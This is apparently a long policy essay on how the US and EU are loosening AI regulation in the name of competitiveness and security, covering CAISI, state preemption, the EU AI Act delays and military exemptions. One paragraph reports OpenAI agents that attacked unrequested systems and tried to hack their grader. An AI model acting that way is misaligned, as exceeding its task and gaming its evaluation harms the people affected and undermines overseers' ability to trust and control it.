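Abiri expects deregulation to reduce security overall, through cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody controls. This forecast is too simple, because developers have their own reasons to install safeguards and some do so without a law. His argument is strongest where the danger comes from a country's own models, since being ahead of China does not protect America from an American system that goes wrong.

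In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei calls this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models). The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. That forecast is contestable, but the incident already shows that a leading developer failed to keep its agents within their task.

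Trump's answer, the Associated Press reported in September, is that winning would itself help deal with the risks. This argument has some merit for foreign threats, since the country with the best AI may also have the best defences. But it gives no reason to expect that the winner's own system will be safe.

Arbel and Tokson go further than Abiri and reject the race metaphor itself. They argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. In business, being first brings little lasting advantage, because customers switch easily between models and care about price and reliability as well as intelligence. Talk of a race can also bring one about, as each side takes the other's investment as a threat and responds with more. They want the United States to aim for AI that is more useful and reliable as well as more capable, and to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does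 for medicines or cars.

Their argument is weakest on superintelligence, the case that matters most to people who believe in a decisive race. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but reply that nobody should build such a system before learning to align it. I think that is a good reason to stop both sides, but not a reason to think the race is unreal.

### The case for speed

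The race argument doesn't require a permanent lead. David Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology instead of Chinese, so his version doesn't depend on superintelligence either. On his view, foreign ministries and companies are already choosing suppliers, and a delay at home can lose customers who won't come back. Arbel and Tokson would answer that customers do come back, because models are easy to swap. But chips, data centres and the software around them are harder to replace, so Sacks probably has the stronger argument here.

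The most practical complaint is about state laws. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't cheaply train a different one for California. If a state regulates how a model is trained or tested, its rule in effect applies nationwide, so the strictest state sets policy for the other 49. Where two states demand different tests, the developer has to run both. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can absorb that cost, but a start-up may not be able to. These costs are real, and a supporter of strong safety rules could want to avoid them too. They justify a single national standard. If the federal government blocks state laws before setting that standard, developers avoid the costs only because they have no rule to follow.

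The small size of America's lead is another argument against domestic rules. If America were five years ahead, it could adopt almost any safety rule and stay ahead. With a lead of eight months, a year-long pause that China ignored would put Chinese developers in front, unless they relied on leaked American advances and so slowed down as well. Critics such as Abiri treat a short lead as proof that racing is pointless, but an official can just as easily conclude that America can't risk any delay. Which response makes sense depends on whether being first by a few months would ever matter, which again depends on self-improving AI.

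According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and that if they slow down more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He wants a year or two, but the Commerce Department puts the lead at eight months. Slowing down without China would therefore provide only part of the time he says is needed, and the rest would have to come from an agreement.

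### September 2026

Stanciuc reports that in July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. In early September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might soon exceed human control. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. On 10 September Trump dismissed fears of extinction.

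At ten in the morning on Saturday 12 September, Washington time, Amodei published his essay. He didn't ask for a halt to training. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices, training included. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law, so he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver.
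3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

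The endorsements came within nine hours. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, which now runs the former xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7pm that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Sacks replied late that night, daring the companies to slow down on their own. He said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that serve the industry they regulate) or an election-season trick. He had a point that companies could start on their own, and Altman himself said that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Sacks's argument was weaker on pace, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

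*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September Trump called America the leader in AI and said he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were raising things that won't happen. In terms of the race models, he treated the contest as highly decisive and the chance of disaster as close to zero.

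The House leaders of both parties offered no concrete measures. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", then added that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat. He proposed one big meeting. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat, called for decisive action to slow development and criticised Republican leaders for sending members home for the end of September.

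There were good reasons to distrust the companies, too. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief asked everyone to slow down. A limit on everyone's pace would suit whoever was in front. Berkowitz suspected that the companies were trying to head off a harsher crackdown, such as the forced pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. Both motives are plausible, but they fit Musk and Altman less well, since a speed limit might have frozen their companies behind Anthropic.

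### After the refusal

Over the next two weeks the administration offered to cooperate with AI companies without compelling them. At the end of September it hosted the signing of the White House Accord, where Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The one-page text mentions future "laws or regulations", which Basu reads as leaving room for a tougher regime. On the same day Trump ordered the change of official vocabulary that The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. As a side effect, a rule against building superintelligence, as researchers use the word, would sound in official language like a rule against all AI.

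Cooperation with China was the obvious way out of the race, and Xi Jinping visited Washington that month. The two governments moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2 October 2026). He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi's.

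Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report, so its report is due about the start of February 2027. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had bad elements that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

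His tone had softened, but his policy had hardly changed. He had already said in Ireland that guardrails were possible, and his condition about China was the same. A task force with a deadline is more than he had offered in September, but it does not bind any developer.

Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. These range from near the bottom of the ladder almost to the top. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So the race argument limits how much restraint even the most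 prominent executive who wants it will support.

### Conviction or cover

Did the rival cause the refusal in September, or did it dress up a decision that Trump would have made anyway?

Commercial interest explains less than usual, because the heads of the leading laboratories were on the other side, but it still plays a part. Chip makers and investors also gain from speed, and many of Trump's advisers come from investing. Sacks was an investor in xAI, Meta and Palantir, and the adviser Sriram Krishnan is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The laboratories were themselves divided. OpenAI's chief executive endorsed pacing a year after its president helped launch a super PAC against rules that might favour China.

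The dispute over chips helps test whether people who invoke the race are sincere. Anyone who thinks the race is a matter of national survival should want to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, has argued for that. Nvidia, which does, has called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. A trade association for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls. Sacks has a strategic reason for his position, since he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. Still, people have cited the race to argue for both more and fewer export controls, and their conclusions tend to match their business interests.

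Ideology explains opposition to domestic AI rules better than rivalry with China does. The Biden and Trump administrations both believed in a race with China, but Biden's added a safety reporting duty and Trump's repealed it within hours of taking office. Some of Trump's officials also doubted that AI as capable as people was close, and Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent a harmful distraction. That doubt weakens the case for safety rules with or without a rival. Two administrations are a small sample, and the models changed a lot between them, but the comparison shows that belief in a race doesn't by itself determine whether a government adopts safety rules.

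Two weeks after American AI developers asked for a mutual slowdown with China, Trump hosted Xi in Washington and turned the idea down. If his only objection to restraint were that China wouldn't match it, he should have wanted to find out whether it would. He may have thought no deal could be verified, or he may have expected to win and preferred that to a safe draw. He may also have believed what he said in Ireland, that the dangers won't happen, which would be reason enough by itself. I think the evidence favours several sufficient causes for his refusal, with the rivalry making a strict limit hard to defend in public and his disbelief in the risk explaining much of the rest.

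A survey experiment could measure how well the argument persuades voters. A researcher could describe the same safety rule to two randomly assigned groups, tell only one of them that China is close behind, and compare support for the rule. The experiment couldn't show whether the officials who use the argument believe it.

Votes in Congress are a rougher measure of the China argument's influence. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws, including existing ones, warned that America would lose to China without it. The House passed the moratorium inside a large budget bill, so few members can have based their vote on that clause alone. The Senate voted on the clause separately and removed it by 99 to 1, although Abiri calls the security framing nearly irresistible. Senators may have been defending their states' powers or worrying about children online. Congress hasn't passed a frontier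 safety law either, but Superville and Tang attribute that to a long-standing reluctance to regulate technology companies, so the China argument may not have been needed to prevent one.

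## How regulators are placed under competitiveness goals

AI developers still answer to a few regulators. A government that wants faster AI development could abolish those regulators, but that takes votes and attracts attention. It can also keep them but rewrite their mission, order them to reconsider past enforcement, block other regulators from acting, or postpone the rules. The clearest example of postponement is from Europe, and the examples of the other methods are from Washington.

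### A new mission

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Its remit covered national security, public safety and individual rights, but it had no power to compel anyone. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute's staff test their models before release.

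In late May 2025, officials were about to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement kept its responsibilities largely the same, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), leaving out the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). A week earlier, he had told an awards ceremony that "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports.

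Lutnick's statement made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. Its staff help companies write voluntary standards and sign voluntary testing agreements with them. They evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. They also compare American systems with foreign ones and assess international competition. They are to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

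The word "demonstrable" favours misuse over loss of control. A tester can ask a model to break into a computer and see whether it succeeds, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model will one day resist correction. Lutnick's list of risks omits loss of control, but the words "such as" leave CAISI's scientists free to study it. CAISI's duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation creates a sharper conflict. If the EU AI Office demanded a safety test that CAISI's scientists thought sensible but the administration thought burdensome, CAISI would have to oppose it.

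MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the US AI Safety Institute's conversion into CAISI as the old core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie was right that the activities continued, since the testing programme survived, but Carvao was right that the aims had changed. Even so, the White House's Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a part in research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems. The plan justified this on military grounds, because commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict, but the research would also help to prevent loss of control.

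Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) four months earlier. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not deal with bias or free speech. So both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and moved towards national security. But British ministers did not ask AISI to defend the industry against foreign rules. Its researchers kept working on loss of control, and in 2026 it was still publishing detailed test results. Like the EU, Britain has less at stake, since AISI mostly tests American models.

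In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission statement on NIST's CAISSI page is almost word for word the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Reopening old cases

Companies learn what an agency will punish from its past cases, so a government can loosen the rules for everyone by having the agency undo a few of those cases. In its Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told the budget office to work with every agency to find and revise or repeal anything that needlessly hinders AI, including guidance documents and agreements between agencies. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

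The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, received the most pointed instructions. It was told to review every investigation begun under Biden, including a 2023 inquiry into OpenAI, to make sure none rested on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It was also told to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

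Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. IAPP's *Can consumer protection enforcement unduly burden AI innovation* discusses the plan's instructions in the context of his claim that he can fire commissioners at will. A commissioner who ignored the plan would risk dismissal.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled a consent order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing tool. The FTC had accused Rytr in 2024 of letting customers generate false product reviews, and the order had banned it from offering that kind of service. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the cancellation the commission's first action to carry out the plan. Only two of the commission's five seats were filled at the time, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025).

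The FTC said it cancelled the order because the original complaint had not shown a breach of the law and because the order unduly burdened innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports the commission's legal argument that the possibility of misuse is not enough to condemn a technology. That is a respectable position, and Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the commission in 2025, had voted against the order in 2024 when he was in the minority. He would probably have cancelled it even without any plan. The second reason matters more for other companies, because the commission could use it to cancel an order with a sound legal basis.

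Rytr is not a national AI champion, and its case did not concern frontier safety. According to Wiggin and Dana, the FTC also said it would keep pursuing people who use AI to break the law or who lie about what their AI can do. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, it had demanded information from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and others about the effects of companion chatbots on children. So the instructions have not stopped the FTC from examining the largest developers, at least where the harm is to children and voters of both parties are angry about it.

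### Washington against the states

The same plan put financial pressure on state governments. Federal agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and to give less if the state's rules might make the funding less effective. The White House said it would not interfere with prudent state laws, but did not define "prudent". According to TechTarget, Consumer Reports complained that states could not tell which funds were at risk.

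By then the attempt to do this by statute had failed. The House's version of the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators first softened it by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions but abandoned it within days, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

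Trump returned to the idea of overriding state AI laws on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, which does not need Congress. Its stated policy was to sustain America's global dominance in AI through a national framework with a minimal burden. He told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous. States on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to override state rules. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws but spare those on child safety.

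A president can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Until either happens, the order works by threat, so a state legislator deciding whether to propose an AI bill now has to consider that it could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

The two main state laws on frontier models have survived so far:

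- California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models, a rare rule about systems that no customer has seen. A breach costs at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under the heaviest duties.
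- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it little more than a week after Trump's order. The version that the legislature passed would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul, whom technology companies had lobbied hard, agreed to sign only after lawmakers accepted changes that brought it close to California's law.

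Neither law requires much beyond disclosure. New York's originally set a condition on release, but it was weakened before anyone in Washington had a chance to block it, so lobbying in the state capital has weakened it more than federal preemption has. Both governors still signed, which is some evidence that politicians in a racing country will not all refuse every limit. But governors don't run foreign policy, and they may care less about the national lead than a president does.

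Preemption has stalled in Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have authorised $100 million for CAISI and put it in charge of licensing independent auditors, which the largest developers would have had to hire. But most Democrats found its preemption clause too broad, and by July 2026 their objections had left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

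Preemption might be fair if states got a federal audit in exchange for losing their rules, as the draft proposes. The 2025 moratorium offered them nothing in exchange.

### Brussels moves its dates

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery and toys.

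In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. A European Commission spokesman said there would be none, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Parliament and the member states agreed to the AI part in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The National Law Review reported that month that the new deadlines were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

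The Commission's practical reason was that the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards explaining how companies could comply, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Without those standards, a bank required to prove that its lending software was accurate and robust would have paid lawyers to guess what counted as proof. The Commission also had an economic reason. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi had blamed heavy regulation for part of the continent's weakness in technology, and the Commission said the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

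Both reasons seem sincere, but the practical one is weaker than it looks, because the Commission was itself late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but they can now wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready much sooner.

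The omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026 as planned. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images, with effect from 2 December. The EU delayed rules that fall largely on European banks, employers and manufacturers, and kept the rules for frontier developers, most of them American. American sellers of high-risk systems also gain from the delay, so the EU did not plan it purely against foreign companies. Still, one would expect this pattern from officials who weigh every rule by its cost to their own industry.

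### Promoter and police officer

CAISI must help the AI industry succeed and also look for its dangers. Three older American agencies had similar dual roles, and after accidents or scandals, outsiders investigated how they had handled them.

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and licensing the stations they built. By the early 1970s the conflict between these two roles was hard to hide. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's reading of a new environmental law made a mockery of the law. At long public hearings soon afterwards, engineers from the commission's own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the official assumptions about emergency cooling, the system that keeps a reactor from melting after a pipe breaks. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving licensing to a new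 Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another body.

The split did not change attitudes at once. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. For example, it was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences.

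The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote air travel as well as to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board had recommended such a rule years earlier, but the FAA had decided it would cost too much.

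That October Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed the word "promoting" from its duties, though the agency still had to encourage civil aviation. Lawmakers said they were addressing a public perception of conflict and did not expect the agency to reorganise. The investigators had found weak oversight but did not attribute it to the wording of the mandate. In 2020 a House committee reported on two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, and found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. The FAA had deferred to Boeing while the company was racing to match a new Airbus, even though the agency no longer had a formal duty to promote aviation.

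The Minerals Management Service provides the strongest evidence against a dual mandate. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission that investigated concluded that revenue had become the agency's dominant goal, at the expense of safety. The agency had raised the idea of mandatory safety-management plans in 1991 but still had no such rule when the well blew out. The Interior Department broke up the agency and put leasing, revenue and safety in separate offices.

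Besides the mandate, the commission blamed problems that splitting an agency does not fix. It traced the immediate causes to management failures at BP and its contractors, and it said the agency had lacked money and expertise for years while industry resisted tighter rules and Congress allowed the resistance.

These cases also overstate the danger, because nobody holds an inquiry into an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry but has had no disaster. They do show how the two roles conflict in practice. Officials seldom have to choose openly between safety and industry, but they decide that a detector costs too much or that a rule can wait another year.

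Unlike the other three, CAISI licenses nothing, so it can't approve a dangerous model, but it can fail to look for a danger or keep quiet about one. According to Transformer, some members of the House science committee saw this risk in 2026 and discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth.

### When a growth goal helps

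Supporters of growth duties reply that a regulator who ignores costs makes bad rules. Such a regulator may keep demanding reports that nobody reads, or set a test that only large companies can afford. The EU's delay partly addressed this problem, since duties without standards would have created paperwork before they improved safety.

The American drug regulator shows how speed and scrutiny can sometimes improve together. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees in return for deadlines on its decisions. It used the money to hire the hundreds of reviewers it needed, and approval times roughly halved by the end of the decade. Critics feared that the deadlines would lead to hasty approvals, and researchers still argue about whether they did.

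Whether a law ranks the goals also matters. In 2023 Britain's Parliament told financial regulators to support growth and international competitiveness, but only as a secondary objective, below protecting consumers and keeping banks sound. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament had dropped an earlier instruction to consider competitiveness because many people thought it had encouraged soft regulation.

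Lutnick did not rank CAISI's duties, and CAISI got the new tasks without much new money. IFP, a think tank that supports the Action Plan's goals, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the plan assigns it. CAISI's budget this year is about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. One House bill would raise the budget to $20 million, the most that committee rules allow.

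### What CAISI can still test

CAISI has continued testing models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. Companies might refuse to do this for an agency they regarded as hostile, which is the best argument for making CAISI the industry's friendly contact.

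CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its testing. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Meanwhile, the White House has taken more control of CAISI. According to Reuters, in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. The three CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House were to report to them.

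In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out Trump's new executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order had assigned other agencies, including the National Security Agency, to build a classified test of AI hacking skills. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for the reports to resume, arguing in a letter that open findings help American companies compete (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

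The pause was not complete, because CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, roughly matched the overall ability of American models released six months earlier and the hacking ability of those released four months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

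Results like these are useful to a racing government because they measure the lead. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April had also supplied the eight-month estimate. But a desire to help in the race and spare American companies embarrassment doesn't fully explain which test results officials stopped publishing. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which would have been useful to anyone who wanted to portray China as a threat.

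The Associated Press overstated the case in November when it reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. It has also published CAISI's advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of models, which bears directly on loss of control. But the public can't learn from guidance of this kind whether a particular American model is dangerous.

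The record of Britain's institute suggests that a better-funded body can find more vulnerabilities. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several that the British testers discovered and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. CAISI's findings are also not binding. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced the model's withdrawal in June, and the results seem to have had little influence on that decision.

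ABC News contrasts this with road safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and use them to write national standards. Critics told the Associated Press that under White House supervision CAISI might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, and outsiders would see the larger budget but not the changes to findings as long as assessments of American models stay private.

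## How military and intelligence work escapes the limits

Developers of frontier models have at least some duties to regulators in Brussels and California. Many of those duties don't apply when the customer is an army or an intelligence service, because most AI laws exempt such customers. A developer's own terms of use may still restrict how these customers use its models, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make one developer delete such terms.

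### Exemption by law

The EU's AI Act has the best-known exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any kind of organisation, so a private contractor that runs a system for an army is exempt, as the army is. The same paragraph leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

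The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, excluded only military systems. National governments added exclusions for defence and national security during the negotiations, and the European Parliament, whose own version had also excluded only military systems, gave way. National security includes the work of domestic intelligence services, so the change also excluded a good deal of surveillance.

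The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. Countries also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though the text adds an understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence agency can therefore ignore the convention's duties, but not the human rights treaties its country had already joined.

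The United States has no general AI statute, so the federal exemptions for military and intelligence work are in instructions to agencies. Under the budget office's rules, which the Trump administration rewrote in April 2025, a department that uses AI for decisions with serious consequences for people must test it first, assess its effects, monitor it and make sure a person can intervene. The rules don't cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence work, weapons and the command of forces. Biden covered those systems separately in an October 2024 memorandum. Its accompanying framework barred agencies, for example, from using AI to remove people from decisions on using nuclear weapons. Exempt systems can therefore still have limits, but a later president can withdraw a memorandum without asking Congress.

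California's SB 53 has a less obvious exemption. Its duties center on "catastrophic risk", which the law defines to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". To protect national security, companies may also black out parts of the documents they publish.

### One model, several customers

A French company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and sells it across the EU must give the AI Office technical documentation, evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. If a bank builds the model into software that decides on loans, that software will also need logs, human oversight and a risk assessment once the postponed duties start in December 2027.

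If the French defence ministry buys the same model, adapts it and uses it to pick targets from drone footage, the duties on systems no longer apply. The ministry doesn't have to keep the logs or provide the human oversight that the act would require of the bank. Even the act's bans, such as the one on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, don't apply. The company still has duties for the underlying model, because it also sells that model to everybody else, but they are less effective in practice. For example, the company has to report serious incidents, but it may never learn of one that happens on a classified network.

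If the ministry later lends the system to the police, the act applies again, since law enforcement is not an exempt purpose. This is explicit in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the act. The exemption depends on how the system is used, so the same software can be exempt in one office and covered in another.

The law is less clear if the company trains a separate model for the ministry and sells it to nobody else. Article 2(3) exempts AI *systems* and doesn't mention general-purpose *models*, so a lawyer could argue that the duties on models still apply. But those duties cover models that a company places on the EU market, and a government could deny that a single secret delivery counts. It could also cite the sentence protecting its national security powers. The government would probably win, and the AI Office might not know about the model.

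In the United States, a developer whose model moves from commercial to military use has fewer duties to begin with. California's disclosure law, SB 53, covers the developer's commercial model. When the Pentagon adopts that model for a weapon, the White House budget office's testing rules don't apply, and the developer's published safety framework doesn't have to address catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's lawful use. A company that trained a model only for the Pentagon would still fall under SB 53, though it would have a right to redact. If a federal agency trained the model itself, California's rules wouldn't apply, because states can't regulate the federal government's own operations.

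### Why governments want the exemptions

In Europe, part of the reason is that the EU can act only where its members have given it authority, and its founding treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU has some role in defence, but the AI Act's drafters thought international law, especially the law of war, was a better place for rules on lethal force. Sovereignty also matters, because voters blame their own government for a lost war or a terrorist it failed to stop, and few governments would let officials in another capital decide which software their soldiers may use.

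The practical reason for exempting military and intelligence work is secrecy. An enemy who read an audit of a targeting system would learn what the system can and can't detect. A public incident report could reveal an operation.

These reasons don't justify exemptions this broad. Secrecy is a reason not to publish test results, but secret systems can still be tested. In 1988 Congress created an independent board, whose staff hold security clearances, to review safety at the plants that make American nuclear weapons. The board can't compel the energy secretary to act, but the secretary has to accept or reject its recommendations in writing. Sovereignty is a reason for the EU not to inspect the French army, but it doesn't rule out inspections by the French government. Critics of the AI Act also point to rulings of October 2020 in which the EU's Court of Justice held that governments can't escape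 EU privacy law simply by citing national security when they make telecoms companies collect or hand over data. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts military and national security work even when private companies do it.

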